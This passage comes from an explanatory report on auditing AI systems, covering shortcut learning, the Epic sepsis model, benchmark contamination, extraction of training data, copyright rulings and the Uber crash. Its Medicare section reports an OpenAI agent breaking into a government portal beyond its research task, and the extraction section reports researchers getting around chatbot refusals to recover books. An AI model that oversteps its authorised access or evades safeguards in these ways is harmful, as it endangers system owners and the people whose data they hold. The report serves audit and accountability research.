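The trivial model does so well because AUC measures how well a model ranks random pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. Based on the numbers of X-rays at each institution, about 73% of these pairs have a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and the trivial model ranks all of them correctly. It ranks the reverse pairs incorrectly, but they make up only 2%. In the remaining 25%, both patients come from the same institution, and the model does no better than chance. Its expected AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or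 0.86.

The same arithmetic explains why the network's own AUC was 0.931 on the combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The network seems to have achieved the higher combined score largely by distinguishing between the institutions. To check whether this was possible, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of images from each institution.

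They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two training institutions. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training institutions. When the rates differed about tenfold, it did better at the training institutions but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates created the shortcut. The size of the drop in performance in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at just one of the two institutions did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the institution where they were trained.

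Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers commonly took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. This made the fault very likely, because anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The model did very well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

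To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that show the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two collections. Adebayo and colleagues later found that a saliency map can highlight a tag in an image even when the model doesn't rely on it. DeGrave and colleagues guarded against this by altering the images. When they replaced a marker with one more typical of the positive collection, the model gave the patient higher odds of COVID-19, and the change was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This confirmed that the model used the markers, as the maps had suggested, and the test requires only black-box access.

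They also found that simpler models, including a logistic regression on features extracted from the images, lost just as much performance at new hospitals. Testing at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts that exist in both its data and the training data. Neural networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images, so a model that relied on either might pass external validation without detecting the disease.

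Auditors can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether "detective" models could separate positive from negative images by a single irrelevant property. They could do so by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This approach requires access to the training data but not to the diagnostic model.

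### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's chief executive put the company's share of American patients at 54%, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

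The model is proprietary but simple, a logistic regression with a training penalty that keeps the weights small. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) records that Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight alerts was for a patient who had sepsis. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so for most of the others, doctors had already acted.

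Epic disputed these findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more sepsis. The objection doesn't affect the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. The researchers' threshold, a score of 6, was also within the range that Epic recommended.

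The two sets of figures differ partly because they define sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when the condition begins. Hospitals also assign these codes only after someone has diagnosed the patient, so a model trained to predict them partly learns to predict what doctors will notice.

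The model's inputs raised a similar concern because they included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model's predictions could simply reflect that suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They recalculated the AUC for 77,582 stays at the same hospital, using only predictions made before certain moments, and did the same for a simple baseline model of their own that had no access to clinicians' orders.

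| Predictions counted | AUC of Epic's model | AUC of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | not given |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In the last row, Epic's model did no better than guessing at identifying patients whom doctors had not yet begun to test or treat. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. An evaluation that counts predictions made up to when the patient meets those criteria therefore credits the model with many that came too late to help.

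Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The baseline model, which could not copy doctors' orders, lost 0.09 between the second row and the third, while Epic's lost 0.15. Less data is available early in a stay, which makes the task harder for any model. The baseline is a different model, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the orders account for less of the drop than the table first seems to show. Whatever the cause, Epic's model did not give hospitals the early warning they wanted.

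Other hospitals had mixed results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within six hours of an alert at two emergency departments in Houston, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external studies, and the 2026 meta-analysis puts the average at 0.65 across 922,754 patients or stays.

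The best evidence in the model's favour is a randomised study of 598 emergency patients. Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control reports that patients received antibiotics after an average of 2.3 hours when the model's warnings were on, compared with 3 hours under standard care. The warnings also went to pharmacists, who valued them most, according to the lead author in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The study can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of involving pharmacists. It is also compatible with Kamran's result, because an alert set off by a doctor's order for a blood culture might still bring the antibiotics forward if the doctor then gets busy.

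Epic replaced the model in the second half of 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work on the replacement in February 2021, four months before the study by Wong, Otles and colleagues appeared, and had adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the new model relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

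The new version is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

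Some problems remain. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients don't have sepsis. The study also excluded patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. And it counted patients as septic only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out cases that nobody recognised. Like the omissions in legal drafts that Williams describes, these failures don't appear in the error rate. As of August 2025, 95 health-care organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

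### Benchmark questions in training data

The usual test for a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions and their solutions. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems of the same type. This fault, usually called *contamination*, belongs to Kapoor and Narayanan's first kind of leakage. Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check directly for contamination. Developers may not know about it either, since a question can enter their data as a translation or paraphrase, or inside text generated by another model.

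Somebody who has the training data can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases, and it requires outside-the-box access. With black-box access, a tester can write new questions of the same type and difficulty and compare the scores. Suppose a model answers 84% of the benchmark correctly but only 76% of the new questions. If it always answers memorised questions correctly, and m is the share it has memorised, then

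0.84 = m + (1 − m) × 0.76

and m is one third. The gap of 8 points would be convincing with 1,000 questions in each set, but with 100 in each it could easily be chance. It might also mean only that the new questions are harder, which is difficult to rule out.

Another black-box method is to give the model the first half of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. If it can do this for long and unusual questions, it was almost certainly trained on them. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

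Another test uses the order of the questions. If the order in the published file is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should be no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. The tester compares the published order with, say, 99 random shuffles. Without contamination, it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking as the most probable. The test requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Casper and colleagues count this as grey-box access, and developers can withhold it. The test also fails if the model was trained on the questions one at a time rather than as a file.

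All of these methods are better at proving contamination than at ruling it out. To prevent it, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend for science in general that an impartial third party keep the test data secret. For language models, this works only while the questions stay secret, and testing a model on the developer's own servers reveals them to the developer.

### Whether opacity is to blame

Leakage can occur in simple models too. Epic's first model was a logistic regression. Its replacement combines many decision trees and is harder to interpret, but it performs better and depends less on doctors' orders. In the COVID-19 study, simpler models relied on shortcuts as much as the neural network did.

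The information an auditor needs to find a leak depends on the kind of leak. A list of inputs may be enough to reveal an illegitimate feature, since a doctor who saw "antibiotic orders" on it could question why they were included. If the model is simple, its weights would also show how much the orders counted. Even if the model is easy to read, an auditor would need the code and the data to discover that researchers had used the test data to fill in missing values. Unrepresentative test data are easiest to spot for someone who knows where the data came from. Complexity adds most to the difficulty when the input is a raw image or text, because a feature such as "Mount Sinai" is not on any list of inputs and no single weight represents it.

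Secrecy therefore seems to matter more than complexity, though the Epic case is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The researchers who exposed the problem did not need the formula because they had the model's scores, the patients' outcomes and the times of doctors' orders, all of which any hospital using the model would have. In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), Epic said that clinicians could hover over a score to see which factors it took into account, that customers could read the details of the model's development, and that a tool let each hospital measure the model's accuracy on its own patients. If so, buyers had access to information that the public did not, and many hospitals could have discovered the problem themselves. According to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them.

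Openness doesn't guarantee that leakage will be found in science either. In AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan mention a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found leakage in it. Nobody has compared how often leakage occurs in open and secret models. The civil-war study can't provide that comparison, because Kapoor and Narayanan could include only papers that shared their code and data. The evidence supports the claim that secrecy keeps some leaks from being found, but not that it causes them.

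### Model info sheets

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a *model info sheet* to address leakage. Its 21 questions require them to argue that they kept the training and test data separate, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases they make claims about. Researchers give reasons rather than raw material, so a reviewer can read the sheet much faster than code.

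Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheets on the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that the sheets would have detected every error. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because they already knew the errors. The original researchers presumably believed their data were clean and might have said so on the form. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a wrong answer could give reviewers false assurance, that filling in and judging the sheets takes some expertise, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Their later checklist, REFORMS, which 19 researchers wrote, has 32 items and also covers other errors, but it has the same limitation.

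The sheets are probably most useful for exposing illegitimate features. Kapoor and Narayanan designed them for scientific papers, not commercial products, but if Epic had filled one out for its first model, it would have had to explain why a tool meant to warn doctors early used the fact that they had already ordered antibiotics. A hospital could have judged that explanation without seeing the formula. For a language model with undisclosed training data, the developer would have to argue that the data contained no benchmark questions, and outsiders could only take the developer's word or rely on the indirect tests. A named reviewer with confidential access to the data could establish more than outsiders could learn from any form.

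## Tests of whether models give away their training data

Benchmark questions in a model's training data inflate its scores. The same data may include novels, song lyrics and medical letters, which the model may repeat to anyone who asks. This repetition is called training-data exposure.

### How a model stores a passage

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fifty tokens of English are about 37 words. The model gives a probability to each token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training data. The model learns only general patterns of grammar, fact and style from most passages, but it learns the exact sequence of a few, so that each token makes the next almost certain. It can then reproduce those passages, even though nobody could find them by searching the file that stores its weights.

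The chance that a model continues a passage word for word is the product of the chances of each token. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the chance is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

or one try in 200. If it gives each token 50%, which is already high for ordinary prose, the chance is less than one in a thousand trillion. Long exact matches therefore hardly ever happen by luck.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish between memorised and extractable passages. A model has *memorised* a passage if the probability it gives the passage is too high to be explained by the probabilities it gives comparable text it never saw. A memorised passage is also *extractable* if somebody can get the model to produce it in a realistic number of tries.

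Extracting training data becomes easier as models get larger and as passages recur more often in the data, according to earlier work summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Repetition matters because each time a passage appears, training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce it. A larger model has more weights, so it can probably memorise a passage exactly without making its other predictions worse. Estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

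### How researchers test for it

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that people could recover hundreds of exact passages from a language model's training data, some of them rare and sensitive, just by querying the model. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, after getting around the training that makes it converse rather than continue a text. They didn't know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in a large collection of likely training text. The longest was just over 4,000 characters (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

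The standard test now gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its known training text and compares its continuation with the other 50. Testing shorter continuations can make a model appear to have memorised text it never saw. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written too late to be in it. With 10-token continuations, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones. Without the later passages for comparison, a study would have counted every match as memorisation, and about a quarter of those matches would have been counted wrongly. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, in a passage that turned out to have been in the training data after all.

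### Books in models that anyone can download

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and at every step calculated the probability that the model would continue the text exactly. They could do this without generating any text, because anyone with a model's weights can calculate the probabilities it assigns to a given text.

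The table shows how much of two novels these continuations covered. All three models had trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. A continuation with a probability of 10% would appear about once in ten tries.

| Model and book | Probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
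| Llama 1 65B, same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised only about 0.6% on average across random passages from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low average while releasing a model that contains whole novels.

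Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. The test covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B but 3.9% and 5.8% in DeepSeek and Alibaba models of about the same size. The share can also change with how much of the original text the model is given. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers gave Llama 800 tokens of the original before each continuation instead of 50.

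In the most extreme case, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model produced almost the entire book. Its output scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The only other text the researchers supplied from the book was the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped.

The researchers also checked their method for false positives by testing it on a novel published after Llama's training ended. The model's chance of reproducing any given continuation was below one in a thousand trillion, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The results for individual books are therefore solid, but they can't be generalised to all of Books3 because the researchers picked half of the 200 books themselves, including many popular ones.

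### Books in commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private and train their chatbots not to recite copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that followed the order of the original.

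| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984* and two out-of-copyright books. But most experiments on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, and all four models failed to continue even its opening.

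The table isn't a ranking, because the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the researchers don't say whether their findings were the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

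*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that a model could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of a book, but there are reasons to doubt this. The study fine-tuned three leading models on novels and then asked them to write passages of other books from plot summaries. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the study counted any match of five words or more. The study also collected about 100 times as much text as each book contains, so common phrases had many chances to match. The summaries were half as long as the passages they described and often contained exact phrases from them. The study removed five-word overlaps with the summaries, but it did not compare the results with those for books the models had never seen.

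Cooper helped develop the rival measurements and so isn't a neutral critic, but the objection is convincing. If ten-token matches produce that many false alarms, five-word matches probably produce more. The study also found runs of hundreds of consecutive words, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Fine-tuning can clearly bring out memorised text, but the 85% to 90% figure doesn't reliably measure how much. Cooper went public because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite it.

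### What courts have made of memorisation

On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests for them. The court also relied on research showing that training data can persist in a model's weights, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The court did not require GEMA to find the lyrics inside the model. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the judges treated the memorised lyrics as copies even though the model stores them only as probability values, and that they held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs.

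OpenAI has appealed. It says its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). That fairly describes what models do with most of their training data. But the statistical relationships in Llama 3.1 70B are specific enough to reproduce a whole novel, so this description doesn't settle whether such relationships amount to a copy.

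The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, holding that a model contains an unlawful copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve the whole work. That decision can also be appealed, and it differs from the approach the High Court of England and Wales took to an image generator in 2025, as Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* notes. The judges heard research on recovering training data and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which keeps an imperfect copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

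In two American cases decided in June 2025, the judges found that training on books can be lawful and noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. The findings on commercial models came later and might not have helped these plaintiffs, since memorisation varies so much between books. Llama, for example, had hardly memorised *Sandman Slim*, which is by one of the plaintiffs.

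### What an outsider can't check

All these tests require a text that the tester already has. Researchers can test for a famous novel because they own a copy and suspect that the developer used it. Nobody outside the company can test for a patient's letter without having the letter. An auditor with access to the training data could solve this by searching it, but access to the weights isn't enough because they contain no list of the training texts. As with the planted faults in AuditBench, data are more useful here than weights.

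When testers have the text in question, they can detect much more memorisation from the model's probabilities than from its outputs alone. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a recent book by the same author that the model had never seen. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. A tester who could only collect outputs would recover 12.3% of the book word for word, even with 100,000 tries at each passage. The least likely memorised passages had a probability of about 10^−21, so producing one at a thousand tries per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

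This is some of the clearest evidence that opacity weakens audits, though auditors need only grey-box access to the model's probabilities, not full white-box access. Whether the hidden part matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A passage that nobody can extract does no harm to a chatbot's users, but it could matter to a court deciding whether the model contains a copy, and it could become extractable as methods improve. One search method already recovers some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 ordinary tries.

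### Was this record in the training data?

A person may want to know only whether a company trained a model on a particular record. A tester can compare the probability the model assigns to that record with the probabilities it assigns to, say, 99 similar records it cannot have seen. If the comparison is fair and the model was not trained on the record, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the record will score higher than all the others.

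Such tests miss most training data, because models don't memorise most of it. When Cooper and colleagues set a test to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the Wikipedia passages that weren't in OLMo's training data, it identified about 2.7% of those that were. At those rates, if half of the suspected records were in the training data, a positive result would be right about 96% of the time, but a record that tested negative would still have a 49% chance of having been used. If only one suspected record in a thousand was used, about 97% of positive results would be false.

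A fair comparison is also hard to arrange because records in the training data are usually older than the comparison records. A model may predict the older records better just because it was trained on so much other text from the same period. A positive result may also show only that the words appeared somewhere in the training data, without showing that the developer used the document in question. For example, Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it could still reproduce parts of it, because the book quotes the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

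### Checking that a record is gone

European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased. A company can easily delete a record from its files, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The company can retrain the model without the record, adjust the weights so that the model stops producing it, or add a filter that blocks it. An outsider who prompts the model for the record and doesn't get it can't tell which of these the company has done.

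Refusals are poor evidence of deletion. GPT-4.1 at first declined to continue the books but then produced more of them. Cooper also describes how Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it. If 3,000 attempts with one prompt all fail, the rule of three puts the chance of success with that prompt below 0.1%, but the failures are little evidence about other prompts.

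An auditor with grey-box access could check whether the record's probability has dropped to the level of similar text the model never saw. That would be better evidence, though another prompt might still make the model reproduce the record. Retraining is the surest remedy if the company also removes every near-copy, but an outsider would need to inspect the new training data to confirm that the copies are gone. American copyright law also allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues note in their 2025 study that this could include models.

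### Consent when nobody knows what data will reveal

Müller argues that deep opacity undermines consent as well as anonymity. People can give informed consent only if they know at least the main consequences, and nobody can know in advance what future methods will find in a dataset. Müller's argument is about datasets, but it also applies to models. A patient who lets a hospital train a model on her letters can't find out which sentences the model will memorise, and neither can the hospital before training.

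The measurements partly support Müller. Text that seems safe under one extraction method may not be safe under the next, so these tests can't guarantee safety. But the risk varies with the data. A letter that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be memorised than a novel quoted all over the web, and the hospital can reduce the risk further by removing duplicates.

Müller also describes a way to limit what anyone could ever learn about one person. In a survey on a sensitive subject, each person tosses a coin. Half of them answer truthfully and the other half answer at random. If t is the true share of "yes" answers, the share that researchers will see is

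observed share = t/2 + 1/4

If 40% say yes, the true figure is about 30%, but a single "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it. This is a simple form of *differential privacy*, which adds measured amounts of noise to data or results. It works well for statistics about large groups but is harder to apply to letters, which lose their meaning if too many words are random.

### The Medicare breach

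A model's complexity explains very little about many privacy failures. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. The agent then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password.

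The agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agent got the files from the server rather than from anything the model had memorised, so none of the tests in this section would have been relevant.

Perhaps nobody knows exactly why the agent kept going when the portal blocked it. That is a case of standard opacity, but it doesn't explain why the Australian government learned of the breach so late. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The company said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime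 minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

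The government would have learned of the breach four weeks sooner from a phone call on 12 August. Being able to see inside the model would not have shortened any of these delays. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to report such breaches, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to. The government plans to introduce one in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

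## Crash investigations and crash reports in automated driving

Two federal agencies may investigate a crash in the United States that involves a car driving itself. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but can't require anyone to adopt them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. Both can demand data that a company would not otherwise publish, so their files contain unusually detailed accounts of what an AI system was doing when it failed.

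Crash investigations and crash reports cover only failures that somebody noticed. They can help establish who could have spotted a particular fault earlier, but not how many similar faults remain in cars on the road.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the software's logs.

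The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labeled each object, for example as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", and predicted its path from the label and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions. An object's direction can't be calculated from a single position, so after most label changes the software treated the woman as standing still.

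| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
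| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

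Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

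The second in which the software suppressed braking is the best-known detail of the crash, but the limit on how quickly it could increase braking mattered at least as much. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking therefore took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour if it had started braking immediately.

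To stop from 44 miles per hour within its braking limits, the car needed about 25 metres while the braking built up and another 16 metres after that. It would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software classified the woman the car hit as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The software's wrong predictions were a more basic fault than the braking limits.

Volvo's emergency braking system might have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the woman's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

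The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and was looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

Many people at Uber could have seen the danger. Its engineers could read the prediction rules, and its operators said they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Managers had reviewed video from inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban in less than a year. But they rarely made such checks, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one.

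People outside Uber had much less information. Federal guidance offered no way to evaluate such a system, and no federal safety rule required Uber to have an outsider examine the design. An outside engineer with the design documents could well have asked how the system would respond to a jaywalker, without needing the weights of any neural network. But Uber had every document and did not deal with the problem, so access to the documents would not have been enough on its own.

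### What a crash recorder keeps

The NTSB could explain the crash only because Uber gave it the software's logs. The Volvo's standard recorders kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data about the car's movement, and the module that records driver-assistance data had stored nothing because those features were off. Investigators used the standard recorders to check Uber's data, and the two sets matched where they overlapped. An independent recorder is therefore useful for checking a company's logs, even when it holds far less data.

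Dashboard video was less reliable. It makes the woman appear to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact, but when police drove the same car slowly toward the site at night, an officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away. At 44 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in nearly ten seconds.

Most new cars have an *event data recorder*, which stores data such as speed, braking and accelerator position. American rules long required these recorders to cover only about five seconds before a crash, and in 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping add a separate recorder that logs when the system is on and when it signals the driver to take over. None of these rules require a record of what objects the software detected or where it predicted they would go, so these recorders alone could not supply the data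 for the table of the Tempe crash.

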